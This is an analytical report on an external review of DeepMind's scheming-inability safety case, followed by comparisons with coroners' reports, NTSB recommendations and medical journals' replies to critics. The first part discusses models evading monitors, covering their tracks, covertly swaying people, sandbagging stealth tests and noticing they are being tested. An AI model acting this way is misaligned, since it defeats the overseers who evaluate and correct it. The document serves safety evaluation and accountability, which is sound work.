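An earlier paper by Stephen Barrett and colleagues favoured inviting reviewers to disprove a safety case. Barrett then led a team of six that tried to disprove Google DeepMind's. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) took them about four person-months. They used Assurance 2.0, a method for building and checking safety cases that team member Robin Bloomfield had helped develop. Some of the others had never worked on a safety case before.

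The reviewers first read the case separately and wrote down their doubts, so that no one's first impression would influence the others. They then spent six weeks on a structured review. They asked what decision the case was meant to support and what system it covered, mapped the ways that system could cause severe harm, and judged how rigorous the argument had to be based on those risks. Next they checked the logic, rated the evidence on a five-step scale from strong confirmation to disconfirmation, and wrote "counter-cases", structured arguments that the safety case fails.

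To check the logic, the reviewers looked for defeaters, which are reasons for doubt that the argument must answer before anyone can rely on its conclusion. For example, a model that works much faster than its human overseers might not need much stealth to get past them. The review lists 20 defeaters and credits DeepMind with raising ten of them. The reviewers object that DeepMind called those ten important but concluded that the case would hold anyway, without estimating the remaining risk or explaining why it was acceptable.

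### Severe harm and the release decision

DeepMind did not define "severe harm" in the safety case. In a related paper, it had described incidents that "significantly harm humanity" and left society to decide the exact threshold. The reviewers therefore defined severe harm as more than $1 billion in economic damage, more than 100 deaths, or thousands of casualties, drawing on New York's AI safety law and British government guidance.

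A company can reasonably say that society should decide how much harm is tolerable. But the safety case depends on how much stealth a model would need to cause severe harm, and that probably differs between a billion-dollar outage and a threat to humanity. Nobody can check that step without a definition of severe harm.

The reviewers also could not tell whether DeepMind had used the case to decide on releasing Gemini 2.5 Pro. They thought of 14 purposes it might have served, from justifying a release to heading off regulation. The company cited the case in the model's public documentation. But the September 2025 version of its *Frontier Safety Framework*, the policy that sets its danger thresholds, described the thresholds for misaligned models as "exploratory" and included no explicit criteria for accepting the risk they cover. The timing does not settle the question either, since DeepMind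 released an experimental version of the model in March 2025, before it published the case. British lawmakers later accused the company of a "breach of trust" over a delayed safety report on the same model (Nolan, 2025, *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*).

The purpose of the safety case also matters for judging the review, because the reviewers applied the standards of a release decision. They faulted DeepMind for having no log of hazards, no numerical risk targets and no system for controlling changes to the model. Those demands are fair if the document clears a product for hundreds of millions of people, but excessive if it is a research paper that sketches a method. The reviewers accept that the gaps reflect the state of the field and are not unique to DeepMind. DeepMind could have shown which standard applied by stating the purpose of the case in one sentence.

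### Does severe harm need exceptional stealth?

The most consequential objection concerns the premise that human employees under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm. In its diagram of the argument, DeepMind listed "threat modelling and examples" as the evidence for this premise, but the reviewers found only a short paragraph asserting it.

They answered with two cases in which ordinary oversight failed even though nobody used stealth. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that disabled 8.5 million Windows computers and cost an estimated $2 billion or more. In 2012 a software error cost Knight Capital, an American trading firm, about $460 million in under an hour.

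These examples are weaker evidence than they seem. Knight Capital's loss was less than half the reviewers' $1 billion threshold. Both failures were also accidents, whereas DeepMind's argument was about sabotage. An accident shows that a disastrous change can get through review, but a saboteur has to know in advance which change will be disastrous and will get through. Companies make enormous numbers of changes, and the famous failures are the few harmful ones that got through. An AI that attempted a disastrous change would probably fail and might be caught.

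Accidents are still relevant, because a model could disguise sabotage as an honest mistake, and one that writes thousands of changes a week gets many more attempts than a human employee. The reviewers' third example, Société Générale, is much more relevant to DeepMind's claim. Jérôme Kerviel, a fairly junior trader at the French bank, hid huge unauthorised bets from its controls, which he knew from an earlier job there. The bank lost €4.9 billion closing the bets in January 2008. Kerviel was trying to make money, not to damage the bank, but he did deceive his overseers. One case can't show how often this happens, but it is enough to show that the premise needs evidence.

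DeepMind's own results also raise doubts about oversight. In one of its stealth tests, models swayed people's decisions without detection 35% to 56% of the time. DeepMind had also noted that companies might supervise AI less closely than they supervise staff, because close supervision is expensive.

The reviewers also disputed DeepMind's argument that a model needs both stealth and situational awareness to cause severe harm. If that were true, showing that a model lacks either one would be enough to rule out such harm. The reviewers replied that either ability alone might let a model cause it. A stealthy model with little situational awareness could find what it needed in its instructions, for instance if an engineer had pasted in internal security documents. They also gave the example of a model that understands its situation and persuades staff to relax controls. This example is less convincing,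 because the model would usually have to hide why it was asking, which takes stealth.

The difference affects how confident anyone can be that the model is safe. Suppose someone is 90% sure that the model lacks stealth and, independently, 90% sure that it lacks situational awareness. If lacking either one is enough to make the model safe, that person can be 99% sure that it is safe. If the model must lack both, the figure drops to 81%. Independence is a generous assumption, because a model that failed the tests on purpose would invalidate both sets of results.

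### How much the tests show

The reviewers counted about three distinct tests among the eleven for situational awareness, because in nine of them the model had to notice the same thing, that it could not finish a task without changing a configuration file. Most of the eleven also took place in a single session, so they would miss a model that learned about its situation gradually through stored memory. The reviewers thought two of the five stealth tests gave meaningful support to the safety case, one in which the model had to cover its tracks and one in which it had to word forbidden content so that a monitor would miss it.

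The reviewers concluded that the results gave moderate support to the claim that Gemini 2.5 Pro does badly on tests like these, but only weak support to the claim that it lacks the abilities in real use. DeepMind mainly tested the model by itself, whereas a working AI agent also has tools, memory and background information, which could provide some of what the model lacks.

The reviewers pushed the point about testing too far in one place. They wrote that systems capable of severe harm typically need a failure probability of around one in a billion, which no amount of outside testing can establish. Their arithmetic is right. If a run of tests produces no failures, the highest failure rate consistent with the results at 95% confidence is about three divided by the number of tests, so establishing a rate of one in a billion would take about three billion tests. But nearly every safety claim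 that AI companies base on behavioural tests would fail this standard, so it is not a particular weakness of DeepMind's. The objection does show that the wording in DeepMind's diagram, "could not cause severe harm", was too strong. The abstract used the more careful "almost certainly incapable".

Sandbagging is a more practical worry, since a model capable of stealth might fail a stealth test on purpose. DeepMind acknowledged this possibility but gave no argument for ruling it out. Gemini 2.5 Pro seems unlikely to have done this, but the worry has grown with newer models. In *Gemini 4 Argon*, Zvi Mowshowitz interprets Google's safety documents for that October 2026 model as showing that it is much more aware of being tested.

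The missing definition, the unsupported premise about oversight, the narrow tests and the unexplained acceptance of known doubts remain. None of these problems shows that Gemini 2.5 Pro was dangerous, and the reviewers don't argue that it was.

### DeepMind's response

Phuong clarified the main claim for the reviewers before they started, but DeepMind does not appear to have replied publicly to the finished review or revised the safety case. In July 2026, Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety* page listed four versions of its policy and did not mention the review. That month, in *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)*, DeepMind's alignment team (2026) still presented the stealth and situational awareness tests as part of its work on misalignment.

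On 17 April 2026, days before the review appeared, DeepMind published a new version of its policy, the *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), with a threshold for stealth and situational awareness. Once a model reaches it, DeepMind will release the model, or put it to high-risk uses inside the company, only after deciding that the remaining risk is acceptable. The reviewers had recommended lowering the bar, and the threshold also refers to a model able to get round "basic oversight mechanisms", which sounds much easier than matching the stealthiest humans.

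The policy came out before the review, and DeepMind gave another reason for the change. *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025), a post that the company updated the same day, explains the new type of threshold as a way to spot "less extreme risks sooner". A draft of the review could have influenced the change, but nothing published suggests it did. DeepMind still gives no figure for severe harm, and it cites the 2025 safety case in a footnote to its definition of "safety case". The new policy requires another safety case only at the higher thresholds, not at the stealth threshold.

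| Question | Public reply to the review | What the April 2026 policy covers anyway |
|---|---|---|
| Each finding answered? | None | The link to release decisions, and partly the stealth threshold |
| Checkable evidence? | None | None on how well oversight works |
| Concedes what is right? | No | Not openly |
| Action and date? | Neither | New threshold from 17 April 2026 |
| Fix verified by an outsider? | No fix | No |

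DeepMind's silence scores badly on these questions, but it doesn't count as self-justification because the company defended nothing. DeepMind may have good reasons for not replying: the safety case had passed its own four-month limit well before the review came out, companies rarely answer academic papers, and staff may have taken the criticism into account privately. But readers can't tell whether DeepMind still believes the premise about human oversight, which matters because the company still points to the old case as an example.

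### What access would have changed

Working from the text alone, the reviewers could find undefined terms, gaps in the logic, overlapping tests and sources that did not support the claims attached to them. DeepMind could not remove any of these findings, because the reviewers had no confidential material to protect. But the reviewers could not detect false statements about what happened inside the company. When METR asked Anthropic about training pressure during its review of the sabotage risk report, Anthropic discovered that its answer was wrong. Reading the published report would not have revealed that error. The reviewers of DeepMind's safety case could establish only that the company had not shown its oversight to be strong enough, and the oversight may have been excellent.

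The lack of access also wasted the reviewers' time. DeepMind had not said whether "internal" use meant use within DeepMind or across all of Google, which had about 185,000 employees, so the reviewers had to consider both. They built their own 11-part model of the system, and DeepMind's tests covered one of those parts. They write that with closer contact, they could have rejected the case early and asked for the missing information before going further.

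Most of the review's recommendations follow from this. Developers should say which decision a safety case supports, which version of the model it covers, which parts they consider weakest, and what would make it invalid. If some evidence has to stay secret, they should say that it exists and what it is for, and show it to trusted reviewers. The company, rather than named employees, should sign the case, partly because people find it hard to take criticism of their own work. Reviewers should form their own view of the risks before reading the developer's.

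The reviewers also want several rounds of challenge and reply, whereas DeepMind's case had one. Finding the time would be difficult. Their six-week structured review would have taken up about a third of the four months that DeepMind expected its case to hold, and they don't know whether a faster review would work. A company that wants criticism in time to act on it would have to share a draft before release.

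## Coroners and crash investigators: replies required by law

Google DeepMind broke no rule when it left the review of its safety case unanswered. In England and Wales, a hospital, prison or company that left a coroner's report unanswered would be breaking the law. The US transport secretary is also legally required to reply to recommendations from the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates crashes. Researchers have studied the replies in both systems, and in a similar one in Australia, so there is some evidence about what happens when organisations have to reply.

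### What a coroner can require

Coroners are judges who investigate violent, sudden or unexplained deaths. If an investigation reveals a risk that other people will die, and the coroner thinks someone should act, the coroner must send a report to whoever may have the power to act. The risk need not have caused the death under investigation. Coroners issued 713 of these "prevention of future deaths" reports in 2024 (Chief Coroner, 2025) and 654 in 2025 (*Coroners statistics 2025*).

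The recipient of a coroner's report has 56 days to reply, unless the coroner extends the deadline. According to the guidance for coroners, *Reports to Prevent Future Deaths* (Courts and Tribunals Judiciary, 2026), the reply must either describe the action taken or planned, with a timetable, or explain why none is planned. Coroners raise concerns but may not say what the remedy should be. They cannot withdraw a report, even one based on a misunderstanding, so a recipient who thinks the report is wrong should reply with reasons for doing nothing.

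Once the report has gone out, the coroner has no legal power to chase a missing reply or ask for more detail about a vague one. The coroner may tell the bereaved family, in neutral terms, that no reply has come, or forward a poor reply to a regulator. Nobody routinely grades the replies. The Chief Coroner, Alexia Durran, thinks coroners are right not to police replies, because they are "judges, not regulators", but she acknowledges that without enforcement some never arrive.

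The Chief Coroner normally publishes both the report and the reply. However, the 2026 publication policy, summarised in the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Reports to Prevent Future Deaths (PFD reports)*, allows the Chief Coroner to decline to publish replies that try to challenge a coroner's decision. This could keep some well-founded disagreement from the public.

### What organisations say when they have to reply

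Ferner, Ahmad and colleagues (2019), in *Preventing future deaths from medicines*, followed up 99 cases in which coroners had raised concerns about medicines. They looked for replies on the judiciary's website, then asked the recipients directly or used freedom of information law. They could analyse replies from 106 organisations in 69 of the cases. Coroners had raised 160 concerns in those cases, and the organisations had taken or proposed 201 actions.

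Staff education or training was the most common response, at 44 of the 201. Organisations changed a process in 24 instances and a policy in 17. In another 22, they said existing policy was sufficient. Ferner and colleagues concluded that few replies offered robust remedies that would work elsewhere.

Safety specialists usually consider training a weak remedy because it relies on people getting things right every time. Suppose a nurse injects the wrong drug because two drugs come in nearly identical packaging. A course can teach staff to read labels carefully, but a tired nurse on a night shift can still confuse the two, and staff who join later may never hear about the case. Changing the packaging, or storing the drugs in separate cupboards, protects patients whether or not the nurse remembers the course. Training is the right remedy when staff lacked the knowledge they needed. But it is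 also cheap and easy to report as complete, since an attendance sheet proves that the course took place even if nobody works differently afterwards.

"Existing policy is sufficient" can also be a fair reply, for instance if one employee ignored a good rule. The organisation would then need to show that people normally follow the rule. Baker, Norris and colleagues (2023), in *Organisational learning, or organised irresponsibility?*, found little such evidence in 210 replies about deaths related to mental health. Organisations tended to send generic answers, cite policies that had failed to prevent the death, and blame someone else. Citing a failed policy is much like Larkfield's appeal to its old tests.

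A smaller study gives a somewhat better impression of the replies. For *More than a paper exercise* (2023), the Independent Advisory Panel on Deaths in Custody examined 20 reports about deaths in prisons, police custody and other detention. Twelve had published replies. All 12 said what the organisation would do or why it would do nothing, and the panel thought they addressed the coroner's concerns directly. Five of the 12 gave no timescale, although the regulations call for one. Coroners told the panel that some other replies looked "cut and paste".

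The panel also heard from bereaved families. In one case, a similar death occurred shortly after an inquest, and the second inquest found that the service had not made the changes it had promised in its reply to the first coroner. Nobody was responsible for checking that it had. A reply can therefore address every finding and promise action without leading to any change.

The prison service told the panel that repeated warnings do not prove it ignored the earlier ones. Many of the warnings concern its system for looking after prisoners at risk of suicide. That system has many compulsory steps and covers many people, so investigators will almost inevitably find a case where staff missed a step. The argument is reasonable, and the service could support it with figures showing how often staff miss steps and whether that rate is falling.

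Some coroners' reports have led to change. After Jimmy Mubenga died in 2010 while officers restrained him on a plane, the coroner's report led the Home Office to review its use of force and introduce a new manual for escorting detainees. In a 2020 survey of coroners, 55% agreed that their reports were effective in preventing deaths, 14% disagreed and 31% were unsure.

### Victoria's compulsory replies

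The Australian state of Victoria made replies compulsory in a 2008 law, after complaints that organisations were ignoring coroners. The duty took effect in November 2009. Coroners can recommend specific remedies, and public bodies that receive a recommendation have three months to say in writing what they have done. They can refuse to carry it out, but the court puts their replies online.

Sutherland, Kemp and colleagues (2014), in *What happens to coroners' recommendations for improving public health and safety?*, thought the written replies could be unclear, so they surveyed the organisations that had received the recommendations. They tried to question the most senior person who knew what had happened, on average 13 months after the recommendation arrived. Of the 153 organisations they approached, 90 took part, covering 164 recommendations.

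The organisations had carried out 60 recommendations (37%) because of the coroner and rejected 45 (27%). In the other 59 cases (36%) they had already done what the coroner wanted, most often because of their own investigation into the death. Coroners took an average of nearly three years after the death to make a recommendation, which probably helps explain why many organisations had acted first. In 12 of the 59 cases the organisations said that the coroner's investigation had helped prompt them, and in six they said that they had expected the recommendation. An outside investigation can therefore have an effect before the investigator publishes anything, as METR's work at Anthropic may have done.

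Organisations mostly gave practical reasons for refusing. They said that 18 of the 45 rejected recommendations were unworkable, 16 had nothing to do with their operations, 11 would cost too much and only three were unclear. Sutherland and colleagues did not check these claims, and they point out that a coroner who has studied one death may know little about an organisation's budget or its other duties. Some refusals were probably justified and others were probably excuses, but the survey doesn't show which were which.

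It is also hard to tell whether the compulsory reply made a difference. For 31 of the 60 recommendations they carried out, organisations said it mattered that they had to reply and that the reply would go online. They cited their reputation for 37 and the prevention of harm for 56. But survey respondents may overstate their good motives. An Australian study published in 2008, before the duty took effect, found that Victorian organisations accepted 39% of recommendations at least in part, almost the same as the later 37%. That study could not classify a third of the responses, so the true figure before the law could have been higher. Sutherland and colleagues say they did not evaluate the law, and they surveyed only organisations that had replied to the coroner.

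### Naming those who do not reply

In September 2024 Durran announced that she would publish the names of organisations that failed to reply to coroners in England and Wales. Conventus Law's *Avoiding The 'Badge Of Dishonour'* reports that she called the list a "badge of dishonour". The first list, published around the new year, covered replies due in 2024. Law firms' counts of the organisations on it ranged from 37 to 50, including universities, police forces and parts of the National Health Service (NHS). At least one of them had replied, according to Clyde & Co's *Coroners seek new approach to encourage compliance with prevention of future death* (2025).

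Publication did bring in some late replies. By September 2025, only 16 of the 713 reports from 2024 (just over 2%) still lacked a reply that was due. Because of that figure, Clyde & Co's *Prevention of Future Death reports* (2026) calls the system broadly effective. Bolt Burdon Kemp's *Why we need criminal sanctions for organisations ignoring coroner's warnings* is more critical, citing a count of 41 organisations on the list in June 2025. Bolt Burdon Kemp represents claimants, and its count may include names left over from the first list.

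The Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's page *Non-responses to Prevention of Future Death (PFD) reports* (2026) lists reports that have not received a reply, and the judiciary removes each entry once the reply arrives. After the June 2026 update, the page still listed 25 reports from 2024, more than the Chief Coroner's figure of 16, so either the page is out of date or the two counts use different rules. The numbers for the next three half-years are 12, 9 and 3. If organisations were replying as slowly as before, the newest group should be the largest, because late replies have had the least time to reduce it. It is the smallest, so replies have probably become more punctual, though coroners could also be granting more extensions.

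It is harder to say how large the improvement has been. The Preventable Deaths Tracker, a university project, found no reply to 28% of reports since 2013 and only partial replies to another 14%, according to Patient Safety Learning. Those figures cannot be compared with the Chief Coroner's 2%, because her office asked every coroner area which replies were missing, whereas a tracker that relies on published documents would miss replies that never reached the website. The prison service told the custody panel that this had happened to some of its replies.

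The list also doesn't show whether replies are adequate. Nobody assesses them, so any reply gets an organisation removed. A hospital that sends two paragraphs about refresher training comes off the list as quickly as one that redesigns its drug cupboards.

### The NTSB's grades

The NTSB investigates every civil aviation accident in the United States and major rail, road, marine and pipeline accidents. It has issued more than 15,500 safety recommendations since 1967 but cannot force anyone to follow them. *Title 49—Transportation § 1135* of the US Code gives the transport secretary 90 days to say whether the department will adopt a recommendation in full, in part or not at all, and to give a timetable for what it adopts and reasons for what it refuses. The NTSB must put the recommendation and the response in a free public database. The US Department of Transportation's *DOT Order 2000.2*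 (2026) shortens the deadline to 30 days for urgent recommendations and requires regular updates on every open one.

This law covers only the secretary. Airlines, manufacturers and other recipients get the same deadlines from the NTSB as a request.

The NTSB writes back to say whether a reply is good enough. It marks the recommendation "open" or "closed", and usually "acceptable" or "unacceptable". In *Responding to our Safety Recommendations*, the NTSB tells recipients to send an update at least once a year while a case is open. If a recipient promises to act, the NTSB marks the case "open, acceptable" and closes it only when the recipient reports that it has finished. A refusal is marked "open, unacceptable" for as long as the NTSB thinks it has enough evidence to ask the recipient to reconsider. If further letters seem pointless, the NTSB closes the case as unacceptable.

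NTSB's *Status Explanation* includes a "reconsidered" grade for cases where the recipient persuades the NTSB that the proposed action would not work or would create other problems. Another grade covers a different remedy that achieves the same aim. Under these rules the NTSB, not the recipient, decides whether a refusal is well reasoned or merely self-justifying. The NTSB closed eight recommendations from its 2019–2020 list of priorities: four with acceptable action, one with an acceptable alternative, one with action that exceeded the recommendation, one as unacceptable, and one because a newer recommendation had replaced it.

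| | Coroners in England and Wales | NTSB |
|---|---|---|
| Who must reply? | Every recipient | The transport secretary, with others asked to |
| Deadline | 56 days | 90 days, or 30 if urgent |
| Required contents | Action and timetable, or reasons for doing nothing | The same, for the secretary |
| Who judges the reply? | Nobody | The NTSB |
| After a poor reply | The coroner may forward it to another body | The case can stay open, with yearly updates |

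The NTSB bases its grades mostly on what recipients tell it. Under its definitions, a recommendation closes as acceptable when the recipient's response indicates that the work is complete. The NTSB can ask for supporting documents, but its definitions don't require an inspection. An "acceptable" grade gives the public more information than it gets about a coroner's report, but it doesn't show that anyone verified the fix.

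### Does grading work?

NTSB's *Safety Recommendation Acceptance Rates by Year* (2009) gives a rate of 80.5% for 1988 and 82.2% for 2008, with no year in between above 82.5%. An undated NTSB press release puts the share of recommendations that recipients have carried out since 1967 at almost 82%. The yearly figures barely change, which suggests that they are also running totals. If so, even a very bad year would hardly affect them.

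Four out of five is impressive for an agency that cannot force anyone to follow its recommendations, but these figures cannot show that grading is the reason. The NTSB has published no comparison with a period or group of recipients without grades. Recipients may also act because crashes that kill many people attract attention from Congress and the press, or because federal regulators can turn a recommendation about aircraft into a binding rule for airlines. The NTSB chooses what to recommend and decides whether the response is acceptable, so, like METR, it partly determines its own success rate.

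In the Victorian survey, organisations said they had carried out or already dealt with 73% of recommendations, and nobody appears to have graded their replies as the NTSB does. The comparison with the NTSB's 82% is rough, because the 73% is self-reported and should be read as an upper limit. Still, the two figures are close enough that a large effect from grading is far from obvious.

There is little research on the correspondence. Roggow (2025), in *Exploring National Transportation Safety Board Aviation Modality Recommendations*, analysed 187 aviation recommendations and found between two and several dozen letters on each. The tone of the letters stayed mostly the same over time. Roggow did not test whether a bad grade made recipients more likely to act.

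Grading certainly keeps refusals visible. The NTSB's database shows which recommendations remain open and who has refused them, and its *2024 Annual Report to Congress* has an appendix on recommendations to the transport department and the Coast Guard that the agency closed as unacceptable. In England, a similar refusal may go unnoticed on a website until another person dies and another coroner finds it.

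### What AI developers could borrow

The rule about contents would be easy to copy. Under the coroners' rule, xAI could not have met its duty to Barton-Cooper with an automated message. Google DeepMind would have had 56 days to announce a change or explain why it planned none, and a short statement that its safety case had expired might have been enough. The studies suggest that many such replies would be generic, but unlike silence, even a generic reply gives critics a definite position to test.

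Keeping cases open, as the NTSB does, would help with promises that nobody follows up. METR's request for better tests in its pilot review would have stayed open until the next review, with Anthropic owing an update. The case on OpenAI's patches to its monitoring system would have stayed open until OpenAI supplied evidence, or preferably until Rein and Kaufman had tested the patches. A grader could also apply the lesson about training to Google's answer to Guan's prompt-injection report. Google added warnings to its agent's instructions, which was much like sending staff on a training course.

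The deadlines would need to be shorter for AI developers. A 90-day wait would have taken up most of the life of DeepMind's safety case, and a recommendation that took three years, as in Victoria, would concern a model that hardly anyone still used.

Other features depend on conditions that AI lacks. A coroner starts with a person who has died, evidence about how, and usually a family that wants an answer. METR's objections to the sabotage reports concerned a catastrophe that has not happened, which makes them easier to put off. If an AI product contributes to a death, the English system could already apply, because coroners may write to any organisation with the power to act. A foreign technology company might not reply, however. The American question-and-answer website Quora was still listed as a non-responder two years after its reply was due, although the list has contained mistakes.

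Crash investigators can also rely on well-understood engineering. One of the NTSB's best-known successes is the ground proximity warning system, which alerts pilots when an aircraft is dangerously close to the ground, and anyone can check whether an airliner has one. No comparable device shows whether an AI model is hiding its goals, the problem behind most of METR's remaining significant objections to the Opus 4.6 report. A grader could not say what would resolve such an objection. Grades would work much better for narrower findings, such as an agent that leaks passwords or a system card that omits a test, because both sides can agree on what would fix them.

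Finally, the NTSB and the coroners are public bodies. Congress tells the NTSB what to investigate, and the agency does not need an airline's invitation. AI evaluators mostly work at a company's invitation, so if one marked a reply "unacceptable", the company could choose someone else next time. The investigators of the Hugging Face breach admitted a similar worry.

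## Medical journals: replies to critics and the effect of peer review

Anyone can criticize a medical study by writing to the journal that published it, whereas AI evaluators depend on an invitation. No law requires the researchers to reply, so their replies show what people do when the only pressure on them is professional. Journals also send papers to outside experts for peer review before accepting them, and researchers have run experiments on what this changes.

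### Who answers, and who judges the answer

The *BMJ*, a leading British medical journal, posts readers' comments on its website. In 2010 it published a study by Gøtzsche and colleagues of how authors dealt with serious comments. Schriger and Altman (2010) wrote in *Inadequate post-publication review of medical research* that the study reinforced a few earlier studies, which had found every aspect of post-publication review inadequate.

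Gøtzsche and colleagues found substantive criticism, meaning a problem that could invalidate the research or make it less reliable, in the comments on 105 of 350 papers from 2005 to 2007. The authors replied in 47 of the 105 cases (45%). Two editors graded each criticism as minor, moderate or major, and the criticisms that got a reply were about as severe on average as those that did not.

The editors and critics also judged whether each reply dealt with the criticism fully, partly or not at all. The editors' average was 1.4 and the critics' was 2.3, with a higher score meaning a worse reply. The scale probably ran from 1 for "fully" to 3 for "not at all", which would put the editors' average between "fully" and "partly" and the critics' between "partly" and "not at all". Neither group was neutral, since critics have a stake in their criticism and editors have some stake in papers that their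 journal accepted. METR is in the critics' position, because it decides for itself when Anthropic has met one of its objections.

Few readers of the printed journal would have seen these exchanges, because only 19% of the substantive criticisms reached print, according to *What do letters to the editor publish about randomized controlled trials?*. Criticism can also be harder to access than the paper it is about. *Post-publication critique at top-ranked journals across scientific disciplines* examined 58 published critiques and found half of them behind a paywall, including seven critiques of papers that were free to read. The *BMJ* now tells authors in its *Rapid responses* guidance that they have an "academic duty" to respond to substantive criticism.

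### How researchers defend a misreported trial

The *BMJ* comments raised many kinds of problems, so the replies are hard to compare. The COMPare project at Oxford University avoided this difficulty by sending many research teams nearly the same letter, about a fault that anyone could check.

A clinical trial measures outcomes, such as deaths within a year. Researchers should list these in a public registry before the trial starts. Otherwise a team could measure 20 things, report the two that favoured the drug, and let readers assume it had chosen those two in advance. CONSORT, a set of reporting guidelines that 585 journals endorse, allows researchers to change their outcomes as long as the paper says so and explains why.

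*COMPare* (Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues, 2019) compared every trial that five leading journals published over six weeks in late 2015 with its protocol or registry entry from before the trial began. Of the 67 trials, 58 (87%) had undeclared discrepancies. On average, each paper added 5.4 outcomes without disclosing that they were new. The team wrote to the journals about all 58 trials, listing the discrepancies without speculating about motives. The *New England Journal of Medicine* (NEJM) and the *Journal of the American Medical Association* (JAMA) rejected every letter they received, and the other three journals published a total of 23.

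Twenty research teams replied to the 23 letters. That is a much higher rate than in the *BMJ* study, probably because 16 of the replies were in *The Lancet*, which mostly printed them alongside the letters. In a companion paper, Goldacre and colleagues report that nearly all the replies contained inaccurate or problematic statements. Some were mistakes about the rules, such as the belief that researchers can choose their outcomes at any time before they see the results. Others avoided the criticism:

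| Defence | What the researchers wrote | What they left unanswered |
|---|---|---|
| Hard work | 13 authors and 44 collaborators had given the trial "almost a decade" | Why the trial's public lists of planned outcomes disagreed |
| A different charge | Their only deviation was recruiting 691 people instead of 600, which was not "a hanging offence" | Three of 11 planned secondary outcomes were missing |
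| Lack of space | The word limit had kept them from fully describing two of three primary outcomes | The paper had room for 16 undeclared new outcomes |
| Denial | It was "reassuring" that the letter showed their article to be correct | The letter had listed two missing outcomes and four undeclared additions |
| Attack on the critics | COMPare had placed itself "outside the research community" | The paper reported 21 outcomes that the team had not planned in advance |

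OpenAI's complaint to Reuters about "several inaccuracies" that it did not identify would fit in the row for denial.

Of the 20 teams that replied, eight (40%) admitted a specific discrepancy, though six of those eight added caveats or made further mistakes. Only one paper received a correction. Goldacre and colleagues give these counts as shares of all 58 trials, which makes the researchers look worse than they should, because 35 of the teams never had a published letter to answer. The best replies were short. One team said it had left a planned outcome, assisted vaginal delivery, out of its analysis plan by mistake. Three other teams admitted to the wrong error, saying they should have updated the registry afterwards to match what they had reported.

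Goldacre and colleagues could not tell which researchers misunderstood the rules and which knew better. They suggest that some replies were "motivated misunderstandings", from people who did not know the rules well, had no wish to learn them, and expected to face only one round of public criticism. That expectation was reasonable, because when the team wrote again to correct errors in the replies, only *The Lancet* printed any of the letters. It printed two, and two other journals accepted comments online.

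Like the critics in the *BMJ* study, COMPare judged replies to its own letters. It reduced this problem by publishing its assessment of every outcome in every trial, and feedback revealed two errors among 756 discrepancies. One team made a fairer objection, that COMPare was also flagging people who had "simply made minor errors of omission" in a registry entry. COMPare deliberately did not judge whether a discrepancy mattered to patients, so its 87% figure measures how often papers broke the rule, not how often they misled doctors.

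### Editors on the defensive

The journals had all been listed as CONSORT supporters, and their editors replied much as the researchers had. NEJM's editors said that any interested reader could compare the paper with the registry and the protocol, a comparison that took COMPare between one and seven hours per trial. JAMA's editors said that inaccurate registry entries were more a problem for the people who ran the registries. In March 2016, the editors of *Annals of Internal Medicine* wrote that choosing outcomes in advance was important but "not an altar at which to worship". However, CONSORT allows changes to outcomes, and COMPare had not asked journals to forbid them.

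COMPare had not found a public protocol from before the start of any of the five *Annals* trials it assessed. Lewis reported in *Journal to Publish Clinical Trial Protocols* that in May, two months after its editors criticised COMPare, *Annals* began requiring authors to publish the original protocol and any changes to it with the paper. The journal had publicly disputed COMPare's criticism, but its new rule made it much easier for readers to catch the fault. In the English prison case, the service promised the coroner changes that it did not make. Both cases show why it is worth checking what an organisation does after it replies, whatever the tone of the reply.

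### What peer review does to a paper

All 58 misreported trials appeared in peer-reviewed journals. Reviewers could have caught the discrepancies, but *Accuracy in detecting inadequate research reporting by early career peer reviewers* reports that they do not consistently check registries for switched outcomes. Peer review may still have some benefit.

Goodman and colleagues (1994) compared manuscripts submitted to *Annals of Internal Medicine* with the published versions. Fletcher and Fletcher (2003) report in *The effectiveness of journal peer review* that 33 of 34 measures of reporting quality improved. The largest gains were in the discussion of a study's limitations, how far its results apply to other patients, the use of confidence intervals, and the tone of the conclusions. The manuscripts with the most room for improvement gained the most.

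Staff editors and statisticians had also worked on the manuscripts, so the comparison cannot show how much the outside reviewers contributed. All three work on every published paper, so there is no natural comparison group. Fletcher and Fletcher, who had both edited *Annals*, conclude that editing certainly improves reports and that peer review "perhaps" does.

Jefferson, Rudin and colleagues (2007) were less positive about peer review in *Editorial peer review for improving the quality of reports of biomedical studies*, a review for Cochrane, a network that assembles medical evidence. They found 28 comparative studies. Nine tested hiding the identities of authors or reviewers and found no clear effect. Only two suggested that peer review as a whole makes papers more readable and generally better reported, and those results may not apply to other journals. Jefferson and colleagues found little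 evidence that peer review ensures quality, but warned that this was not evidence that it fails.

Randomised trials have tested individual changes to peer review, and adding a specialist reviewer has given the best results. *Statistical reviewers improve reporting in biomedical articles* describes a trial in which some manuscripts were assigned an extra reviewer with statistical training. This raised quality by 5.5 points on the Goodman scale, about a third of the 15-point lead that accepted papers initially had over rejected ones. *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review* pools two such trials and estimates the gain at 0.58 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.19 to 0.98). At the central estimate, the average paper reviewed by a statistician would score higher than about 72% of papers that were not. The same research team ran both trials at one Spanish journal,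 with only 105 manuscripts in total.

Asking ordinary reviewers to be more thorough did much less. In the Spanish trial, suggesting a checklist to them added 0.9 points, which could have been chance. Speich, Mann and colleagues ran two larger trials, described in *Reminding Peer Reviewers of the Most Important Reporting Guideline Items*, in which some reviewers got an email reminding them to check ten important items that authors often report badly. In published plans for trials, authors reported 46.1% of the items adequately when reviewers had received the reminder and 45.6% when they had not. In published trial results, the figures were 67.4% and 65.9%. Neither difference was distinguishable from zero.

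A newer study, *Changes to Research Article Abstracts Between Submission and Publication* by Kotanidis, Gorey and colleagues, compared the abstracts (summaries) of papers submitted to NEJM in 2022 with the versions later published there or elsewhere. The papers included 496 randomised trials, 340 of which NEJM had rejected, according to HealthDay's *Peer review editorial process yield improvements in RCT abstracts* (2025). Physicians scored changes to four parts of each abstract: the trial's design, main outcome, harms and conclusion. A part scored +1 if the published version was substantially better and −1 if it was worse. The average gain was 0.9 out of a possible 4, and the conclusion changed most often. At five top general journals, 72.1% of abstracts improved in at least one part, compared with 48.3% at other journals. The physicians did not know which version was which, but the researchers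 all held positions at NEJM, one of the five top journals.

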